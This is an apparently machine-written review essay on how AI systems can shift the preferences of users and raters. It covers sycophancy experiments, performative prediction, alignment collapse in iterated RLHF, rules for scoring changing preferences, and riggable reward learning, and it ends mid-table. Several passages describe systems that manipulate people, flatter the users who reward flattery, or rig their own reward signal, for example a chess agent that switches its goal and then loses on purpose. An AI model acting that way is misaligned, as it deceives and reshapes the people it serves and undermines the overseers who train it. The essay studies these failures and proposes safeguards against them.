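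These preferences are consistent if people like moderate agreement best. They prefer approval to condemnation from a machine, and they like the mild support of current assistants at least as much as gushing. People with money at stake in a decision may also value usefulness more than people who are upset about a friend. On this evidence, training on average ratings would make a harsh assistant more agreeable, but only until it was about as agreeable as current assistants. The evidence is less reassuring for a system that can tell its users apart, since Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant learned to flatter only the 2% of users who rewarded it.

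### Changes that last or spread

Conlon and Schwardmann, and Cheng and colleagues, each took all their measurements within a single session. The session in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* lasted an hour, which was long enough to check for a trend, and the assistant's effect was about the same in the last five decisions as in the first five. Researchers have to measure people's judgement later, or on other questions, to find out whether a system has changed it.

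The best evidence of a lasting change in belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in that theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, so the conversation may have changed the standard people use to judge such claims in general. This effect is the opposite of the recommender's effect on Bob. The chatbot's task was to persuade, and nobody trained it to earn approval, so the experiment shows that a short conversation can change beliefs but leaves open how an approval-seeking system would use that ability.

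*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a less welcome shift. It compared a chatbot tuned to influence moral judgement with a control chatbot, and tracked changes in participants' ratings of how immoral behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved. Such ratings reflect a person's standards more directly than a choice about money does. But someone who later rates the same behaviour more leniently may just remember an argument about that case and judge everything else as before.

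The 53 participants showed no significant difference in how much they liked the two chatbots or how convincing they found them. The paper takes this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. This inference is weak because a sample of 53 can easily miss a modest difference, and people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. If the inference is right, developers can't rely on users to report that a system has changed their values.

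*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, on judgements that have fairly clear right answers. In one, people glanced at a group of faces and judged whether the group looked happier or sadder on average. An algorithm trained on slightly biased human answers became more biased than the people who gave them. New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the algorithm's answer, and over many rounds their initial answers became more biased too.

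People answered before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they can't have been copying it. They had started to see the faces differently, and this is the clearest case here of a changed standard. Their bias grew more than that of people who interacted with other people. Cheng and colleagues cite the work when they warn that AI can entrench people's biases, especially when people don't realise that it influences them. But the judgements were quick and difficult, and nobody had much reason to defend their first impression, so a standard for good career advice may be harder to shift.

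A writing assistant can change what people write without changing what they believe, so experiments need to distinguish the two. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, perhaps only because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing. But their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way, so at least some of them had also changed their stated opinion. Because the survey came soon after the writing, it does not show how long the change lasted.

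Researchers have tested ranked feeds for longer, with mixed results. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for thousands of consenting users (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms, but three months of the chronological feed did not significantly change their political attitudes or polarisation.

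Before the 2024 election, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change on X than switching users to a chronological feed. For ten days, they showed 1,256 users either more or less content expressing hostility towards political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that this moved users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources, so opposite effects may have cancelled out.

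Both feed experiments measured political attitudes. Neither had users rate the same posts at the start and end, so they can't show whether months with a ranked feed change what people find worth clicking on.

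## Retraining a reward model on data the system produced

The score a developer trains against can drift even if users' standards stay the same, because many developers retrain the reward model on outputs that the system produced. After each round of RLHF, people compare answers from the new policy, and the developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons before optimising the policy again.

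They repeat the process because a reward model learns from one policy's answers and then has to score another's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones. Even unlimited comparisons of old answers may then not produce the best policy.

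*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews two kinds of change that a deployed model can cause in its own data: covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to outcomes stays the same, and concept shift, where the rule changes. If a policy's answers change while the raters' standards stay the same, only covariate shift occurs. If the standards change too, there is also concept shift. The reward model's scores can change in either case, so a change in scores is not evidence that the raters' standards have changed.

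Retraining often works well when the raters are steady. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of reward-model training and policy optimisation, with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive under the same pressure after four. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained. The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from its original version each round. A policy that continued from an over-optimised version was hard to correct.

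### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be retold with a video site. Suppose people click on a certain video 70% of the time when the site predicts a 50% chance of a click. The site promotes videos it expects people to click, so each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the click rate. Predicting 70% therefore raises the click rate to 74%. Retraining gives a prediction of 74%, then 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the click rate.

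This is a stable point, meaning that retraining on the data the model generates returns the same model, but it does not have the smallest error. If the site predicted 83.3%, the click rate would be 76.7%. The prediction would be too high, yet the mean squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because clicks are easier to predict when they are closer to certain.

A model can therefore reduce its error by learning (fitting people as they are) or by steering (changing people's behaviour so that it is easier to predict). According to *Performative Power* (2022), the more power a firm has over its users' behaviour, the more it can gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo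 Chamber*, add that stable points can be far from the best available, where "best" refers only to the model's error. The people whose clicks became more predictable may be no better off.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved. If raising the predicted click rate by one point had raised the actual rate by more than one point, the site's predictions would have climbed until they reached their maximum.

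### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

A developer usually collects feedback from some users and wants a system that works for many more. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a system generalises in this way when it changes the people it learns from. Its main example is an employment office that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends the people at highest risk to job training. If the training works, it changes the records the office uses to build its next model.

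There are proven upper bounds on how much worse a model can do on the wider population than on its training data. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Another part increases with the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the model's predictions. If people react strongly, this part can grow exponentially over repeated retraining.

To illustrate this, they used German records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% confidence, the bound was about 0.30, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% for everyone. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of the bound and the changed records for 0.29. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, not a measured error. The records don't include the predictions a real office would have made, so the 1,816 people stand in for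 people who reacted to a prediction.

In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend using the first model, trained before anyone had reacted, for people outside the sample. The later data are still useful for estimating how strongly the wider population will react. Their proofs assume a simpler kind of loss function than neural networks have, but the trade-off probably applies to chat assistants too, so that the more an assistant has changed its current users, the less useful their ratings are for learning what other people want.

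### A policy that moves first

In RLHF, the policy's answers affect the reward model that later scores them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model responds by fitting people's verdicts on the policy's answers.

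Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. Write F(θ, φ) for the policy's expected score minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) for the reward model that results from retraining on answers from policy θ. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only ∂F/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest of the gradient, the steering term, measures how changing the policy affects its score by altering the next reward model. Including this term is equivalent to giving each answer a bonus or penalty, depending on whether training the reward model on that answer would raise or lower its scores for the policy's answers overall.

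Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term can cause alignment collapse. The policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. A simplified version of one of their proofs shows one way that honest ratings could reinforce an error.

Suppose an answer is a single number y, such as how emphatic it is. Its true value V(y) peaks at 10 when y is 3.46. The reward model is a straight line, w·y, so more emphasis either always raises the score or always lowers it. The policy maximises this score minus 0.1y², which plays the role of the KL penalty, so its best choice is y = 5w. After each choice, people rate the answer at its true value and the developers adjust w slightly to fit the rating.

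Suppose w starts small and rises. When the policy reaches the ideal answer, the reward model scores it at only 2.4, below its true value of 10, so the developers raise w further and push the policy past the peak. With the constants from one of Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, the process settles near y = 5, where the answer's true value and its score are both about 5. The reward model is now accurate on the only answer it receives, so further ratings don't change it, and the policy stays at about half the possible value.

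A policy with foresight would avoid this. Whatever y it chooses, retraining will bring the score to V(y), so it does best by maximising V(y) minus the penalty. It picks a y of about 3.35, worth 9.96. More generally, if developers fit a reward model with a constant term by least squares, using only ratings of the current policy's answers, the average score on those answers equals their average rating. A policy with perfect foresight would then maximise the ratings it will receive, minus the penalty.

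### Putting the steering term back

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. They replace it with a simpler quantity, the effect that training on an answer would have on that same answer's score. In the simplest case this is

−(r(y) − V(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where r is the reward model's score and ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly that score responds to changes in φ. The correction lowers the score of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one.

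If γ is the weight of the correction and c = γ‖∇r(y)‖², the corrected score is

(1 − c) · r(y) + c · V(y).

This "relaxed" version mixes the true value into the reward. A developer who knew the true value wouldn't need a reward model, so a second, "lookahead" version compares the last two reward models instead. If the latest retraining lowered an answer's score, the answer had probably been overrated, and the correction lowers its score further.

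They first tested the relaxed version, where they could define the true value. Each answer was a list of ten numbers, and the true value peaked at 10 at one point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged to it. This held across five random seeds.

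This supports the diagnosis more than the remedy, because the corrected policy received information about the true value that the ordinary policy lacked. In a related simulation with a linear reward model, c is 1.2 for the ideal answer, so the corrected score gives the true value more than full weight.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that developers can often avoid collapse by ordinary means. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated it. Keeping the last 500 answers instead of 50 did not reliably help, but keeping all of them let the ordinary policy approach the peak. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that training on every comparison collected so far works best.

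### The test with Llama

For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, for 500 rounds. In each round the model wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring answer, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama served as the rater. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

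| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed correction against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on general knowledge tests were about the same for all three models. The relaxed correction had a clear advantage, but it had access to the rater's opinion when choosing among answers. The lookahead version, which a developer could use in practice, had a much smaller advantage. That advantage had a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.057 on a two-sided test, and the team trained each model with only one random seed.

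The frozen rater scored an answer by the probability the original Llama assigned to its text, not by its truth or helpfulness, so the correction partly pulled the policy back towards the original model. The published comparisons don't include the untrained Llama, which might have done just as well. Some of the wins may also reflect caution, because the judge had instructions to penalise confident falsehoods and the relaxed model sometimes declined harmless questions, including one about what percentage of the brain people use.

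### When the raters move too

Foresight helps in these experiments because the raters keep reporting the true value, so a policy that maximises its future ratings has to produce better answers. In cases like Bob and the conspiracy theories, the policy's answers can change the raters, so foresight also gives the policy an incentive to make them more generous.

Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer 8 and a plain answer 7. Raters would currently give them 4 and 7. After months of flattery, the same raters would give them 9 and 7. The table uses the relaxed correction with c = 0.5, so each corrected score is halfway between the reward model's score and the rating.

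| Score used for training | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 8 | 7 |
| Corrected with the raters' original standard | 6 | 7 |
| Corrected with the raters' later standard | 8.5 | 7 |

The correction removes flattery's advantage as long as the raters keep their original standard. Once they come to like flattery, the same formula treats the flattering answer as underrated and raises its score.

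The lookahead version is also limited because it detects only whether an answer's score rose or fell in the last retraining, not why. A score may rise because the reward model used to be wrong or because the raters have changed, and the correction adds a bonus in both cases. In the Llama test, about 93% of the lookahead estimates correctly showed whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident, but the rater in that test could not change.

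Keeping all past data doesn't solve the problem either. If raters score flattery 4 in three batches of data and 9 in a fourth batch of the same size, a reward model that fits the average will score it 5.25, which matches neither standard. A model trained only on the newest batch would score it 9, fully adopting the later standard.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which one short video about what an AI agent could do significantly changed which of its behaviours people preferred. The paper suggests showing raters fresh demonstrations from the current policy between rounds of training, so that they judge it with accurate expectations. It calls this calibration if the demonstrations represent the agent's actual behaviour and manipulation otherwise. But even honest demonstrations make the ratings depend on the policy, and a policy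 trained to account for future ratings could gain by behaving in ways that make raters more generous later.

Ordinary training ignores this opportunity along with the rest of the steering term. This loses a useful correction but also weakens the incentive to change the raters. A change in the policy alters the next reward model by changing both which answers people rate and how they rate them. In principle, developers could make foresight safer by including only the first effect, but to calculate it, they would need to know how the raters would have judged the new answers if the system had never influenced them.

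## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even if developers knew exactly how users would have judged without the system, they would still have to decide whether to hold users to that judgement. People learn and mature, so a system that served only the preferences they started with would hold them back. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either ignore a rule she made for exactly this situation or override what she wants now.

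Preferences also change when no AI system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly over each person's three to five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but a record of someone's choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

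### Eight rules for scoring a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that deals with the same person over H steps. Real-time reward, the objective that made it worthwhile to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, scores each step with R_θₜ, the person's standard at that step. Several others use a different θ. Initial reward uses θ₀ throughout, final reward uses θ_H, and privileged reward uses a fixed θ* that the developers consider correct.

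| Rule | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: score each step by the person's standard at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final: score everything by the person's last standard | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial: score everything by the person's first standard | Seems to remove any reward for changing the person | Can cause lock-in, or push the person away from the first standard |
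| Natural shifts: score by the standards the person would have had without the system | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained: use real-time scores, but forbid any change to how preferences develop | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic: count only the present step | Gives no credit for later effects of changing the person | Still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
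| Privileged: score everything by one chosen standard | Works well if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and the system may push the person away from the chosen standard |
| Unanimity: act only if no version of the person would prefer inaction | Leaves no version worse off than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward favours manipulation more than real-time reward does, because converting Bob becomes worthwhile after one step instead of three. The converted Bob gives the conspiracy content 100 points, while the original Bob would have given 10 for doing nothing. The original Bob's score of −100 for the content no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary RLHF, in which annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

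### How serving the first preferences goes wrong

Initial reward can reinforce a person's harmful preferences, even though it seems safe because changing the person can't change the standard used for scoring. Suppose developers fit a reward model to Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on that model would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

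The system may also get more reward by preventing a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. Putting a single onion in a pot shifts the player's tastes halfway towards onions, and they may then deliver fewer soups. A robot partner that maximises the player's initial reward would therefore do best to block the player from using onions, even when an onion would help the team. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may express the same preferences again.

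Optimising for initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

As a poet, Derek gives each step of his life −10 points. Suppose the ambitious Derek would have given the same step 10 points, and each step of his present life 0. Over ten steps of poetry, initial reward totals 100, while Derek's own scores at the time total −100. The assistant maximises its reward by making him a poet and keeping him one, even though becoming a poet makes him lose the ambition.

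Scoring by natural shifts gives the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, so this rule also uses the ambitious Derek's standard. An assistant maximising myopic reward encourages him too, because the ambitious Derek approves of the first push.

Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable for a system to keep someone permanently unhappy for the sake of a goal the person no longer has, though they say readers may disagree with their verdicts. One could argue that the assistant did Derek no wrong, since he had already accepted that poetry might not make him happy. Apart from a well-chosen privileged standard, only the constrained rule and the unanimity rule leave both Derek and the original Bob alone, by having the system do nothing in both cases.

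### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, has two parts. First, a policy π must be at least as good as inaction by the standard of every version of the person that some policy could produce:

E_π[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] ≥ E_noop[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] for every reachable θ.

Each version scores the whole course of events, including steps at which the person would have had a different standard. Among the policies that pass, the system must also use one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

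The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, and the rule doesn't determine which. Applying the rule doesn't require comparing one version's points with another's, so it avoids the assumption that made real-time reward doubtful in Bob's case.

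But one objection is enough to block a policy. By the original Bob's standard, showing him conspiracy content is always worse than doing nothing, and showing him more later can't make up the loss, so the rule rejects any policy that might show it. The rule also forbids the AI trainer's nudge to Diana, because her case has the same numbers, even though she would later be glad of it.

The rule counts every version of a person that some policy could bring about, so versions that don't exist, and might never exist without manipulation, can also block a policy. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to check sources. The original Bob gives this 20 points and doing nothing 10, but the converted Bob gives it −120 and doing nothing −100. The lesson therefore fails under the rule, even if nobody has ever shown Bob a conspiracy video.

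Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the rule, which makes the rule so cautious that it is trivial. This is slightly too strong, because in Taylor's case inaction passes the first part of the rule but fails the second. But Carroll and colleagues agree that in many settings only inaction will pass. They suggest that developers in such settings should ask whether to build the system at all.

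The rule extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, as it would with the converted Bob, so he required people to approve both before and after the nudge. This stricter test protects Bob but also rules out any change that people can appreciate only after going through it.

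### Why the same numbers can describe help or manipulation

Suppose the assistant should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one. A ninth rule of the same kind would have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, even if there is exactly one right answer.

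A critic could say that the description is incomplete. If Diana signed up for the trainer and Bob never asked for conspiracy videos, developers could record that difference and let a rule use it. Carroll and colleagues reply that recording everything that matters morally, or getting people to express it as scores, would be very hard in practice. They also mention letting people score changes in their own preferences, which their model does not directly allow.

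The critic is right that a richer description could separthe two cases. The argument shows only that these scores and transitions alone can't determine legitimacy, and leaves open whether another formal description could. But somebody must still make the moral judgement that consent belongs in the description and, say, the colour of the app doesn't. The argument also depends on the two cases having different right answers. Someone who thinks nudging a tired woman against her wishes is paternalistic could accept one rule for both, and Carroll and colleagues mark the nudge as hard to assess.

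### Parfit on past and future desires

Long before AI assistants existed, philosophers asked which of a person's desires should count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the view that a rational person gives equal weight to their past, present and future desires. He argues that this view is hard to believe about past desires and indefensible about some future ones.

Some desires are conditional on the person still having them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like it then. Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it, wanting the city saved whether or not he goes on caring. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If past desires counted as much as present ones, and strong desires counted for more the longer they lasted, he might have to keep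 paying for something he no longer wants and will never want again. Parfit himself most wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24, then lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. He doubts that the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

Parfit discusses future desires using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value wealth and security in twenty years. Giving his present and future desires equal weight would require him to make allowances now for values he considers worthless, and perhaps to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational. He argues that when desires rest on values or ideals, people must give priority to the values or ideals they now accept. If they expect to grow wiser and can already see which later view will be better justified,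 they have in effect adopted it.

This suggests that Alice's assistant should ask whether she has reconsidered how much her diet matters or merely has a craving. Her present values support the order if she has reconsidered, and the refusal if she still believes she should eat well. Either way, the assistant would be following values she holds now, which may differ from both her old instruction and her latest request.

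But manipulation can change a person's values as well as their desires, so the converted Bob would also give priority to what he now believes. Parfit allows that a change of mind can be a corruption, and says that people who expect to become less wise should give more weight to what they used to value. That advice helps only those who recognise the corruption, or who see it coming and leave instructions. Parfit was also asking what is rational for the person who has the desires, and an assistant acting for somebody else can't simply assume that that person's current beliefs are the best justified.

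He raises a different objection himself, that I have no reason to assume I am more likely to be right now than at other times. He replies that this objection, if it succeeds, applies equally to the assumption that I am more likely to be right than other people. It would then support giving weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, rather than to all the values of one life.

Philosophers disagree about whether past desires should count. Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* raises doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a recorded University of Oxford talk, reaches a conclusion closer to Parfit's, arguing that even people who think well-being consists in getting what one wants must deny that fulfilling desires a person no longer has adds to it.

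### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge a change by how it happened rather than by whether the new values are better. Nora Ammann takes this approach to what she calls the value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that people's values are malleable, that AI systems increasingly affect how they develop, and that some changes are legitimate and others aren't. Developers therefore have two duties, to keep their systems from causing illegitimate change and to keep them from preventing legitimate change. Lock-in violates the second even if the user never complains.

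Ammann tentatively judges a change in preferences by how far the person determines the process themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and keeps going to concerts until they love it, passes this test. The test is failed if a cult uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make someone love jazz, even though the new taste is the same. A person who comes to love jazz as their video feed gradually fills with it falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to change their taste, and the feed serves the company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing.

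This test depends on information that the numbers for Bob and Diana don't include. If Diana chose the trainer and can switch it off, nudging her looks much better than converting Bob. But people can freely begin a process that takes away their ability to judge it. Someone might join an extreme group through a series of voluntary steps, each making the next seem more reasonable, until they could leave but no longer want to. The test can also be too strict, because some worthwhile changes are hard to stop halfway, even though the person might approve of them both before and after.

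Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean missing good changes, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse. She presents self-determination as a starting point, allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and wants to test the idea against parenting and education, which are hard cases because children can't choose most of what shapes them.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions in place of a single test. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only with policies that meet all five. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values.

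| Condition | What it requires | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between a person's layers of preference stays below a limit | A system could reduce conflict by weakening someone's ideals |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person has little regret about what happened | A manipulated person may have no regrets |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within set distances of where a baseline policy would have led | The baseline may itself be harmful |
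| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences don't grow, on average | Someone must decide what counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it keeps their options open | People sometimes have good reason to close off options, as Alice did |

The conditions partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. The converted Bob would meet the reflective endorsement condition, because he is glad he changed. But if the conspiracy theories are false, converting him violates epistemic integrity, and a strict enough limit on influence would also forbid it. Diana can be nudged without being made to believe anything false. The framework can therefore distinguish the two cases by including beliefs, which the original numbers left out. This would not help with a change of taste that involves no factual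 error, such as coming to prefer flattery.

The objection to inner coherence is harder to answer. Someone who drinks too much and wants to stop has conflicting preferences, and losing the wish to stop would resolve the conflict. Kanwal and Tran intend practical goals to change to fit deeper commitments, but the measures of conflict they suggest don't distinguish this from the reverse.

Bounded influence is the condition closest to the idea of induced drift. Let θₜ represent the person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The gap between them is

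Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran require the gap to stay below δ_max at every step, and the sum of the gaps over all steps to stay within a budget B.

The condition counts a shift in preferences again at every step, so a small permanent shift can use more of the budget than a large temporary one. If a preference is a number from 0 to 100, a permanent shift of 2 points uses 100 points of the budget over 50 steps, while a shift of 10 points that disappears after 5 steps uses only 50. The limit δ_max is meant to control the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, however slowly the person got there. The formula also compares averages, so it would register no influence from a feed with an even chance of moving someone 20 points up or 20 points down. Developers could fix this last fault by comparing the full range of likely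 outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does.

Choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing students with those taught by a human, since education is supposed to change people. But someone addicted to gambling may gamble more without intervention. Measured against that baseline, recovery would count as influence, and the limit that protects people from manipulation would also restrict treatment. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a course involving addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve the person's agency. They leave the choice of distances, limits and baselines open, saying that it requires further moral judgements about which changes count as improvements.

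## Objectives that refrain from exploiting or changing the judge

Developers who have decided which of a person's preferences should count still need a training objective that doesn't reward the system for changing those preferences. If they know of a particular error in people's ratings, they can penalise it, as the agreement penalty does for replies that endorse a false claim. If they don't have a list of errors, they can use four other methods. They can judge the system by a standard it can't influence, leave out reward that comes from changes in the person, penalise changes that a model predicts, or optimise less hard. Each method gives up some approval the system could have earned.

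### A standard the system can't steer

Some systems learn what people want while acting on what they have learned so far. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show that such a system can gain by steering its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who aims to be a banker earns a reward of 10, while one who aims to be a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the best policy is to ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen the goal by choosing which parent to ask. An assistant would be in a similar position if it could choose when to ask a user for a rating, such as just after a compliment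 or a week after its advice had failed.

Write P(R | h) for the probability that the goal is reward function R after a history h of actions and answers. The learning process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R,

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always produces the banker's reward function and asking the father always produces the doctor's.

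A riggable process can lead a system to accept a loss that none of its possible goals would justify. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, whatever the goal, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored one point more by either the banker's or the doctor's standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process does under some relabelling of its reward functions.

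Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that changes its goal to a win for the opposing side. With or without the switch, there is a 50% chance that the goal is a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system flips the switch and then deliberately loses the game.

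The stronger property, uninfluenceability, rules this out. It requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the system's actions can't alter. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Actions can reveal which environment the system is in, and therefore its goal, but they can't change the goal. This holds for the child if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals what both think. It fails if an independent coin toss decides each parent's answer. That process is unriggable, since both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but whenever they disagree the goal depends on whom the child asks.

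Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine telling a system to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what the person would have written had nobody turned the system on, tampering with the envelope is useless. Formally, the developers choose a baseline policy π₀ and work out what the learning process would have concluded under it in each environment:

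P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

The test of this "counterfactual" method used a small grid. The learner starts one square from some money, which stands for banking, and one square from a stethoscope. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The baseline policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer sets the standard. The table shows the reward each learner earned by that standard.

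| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
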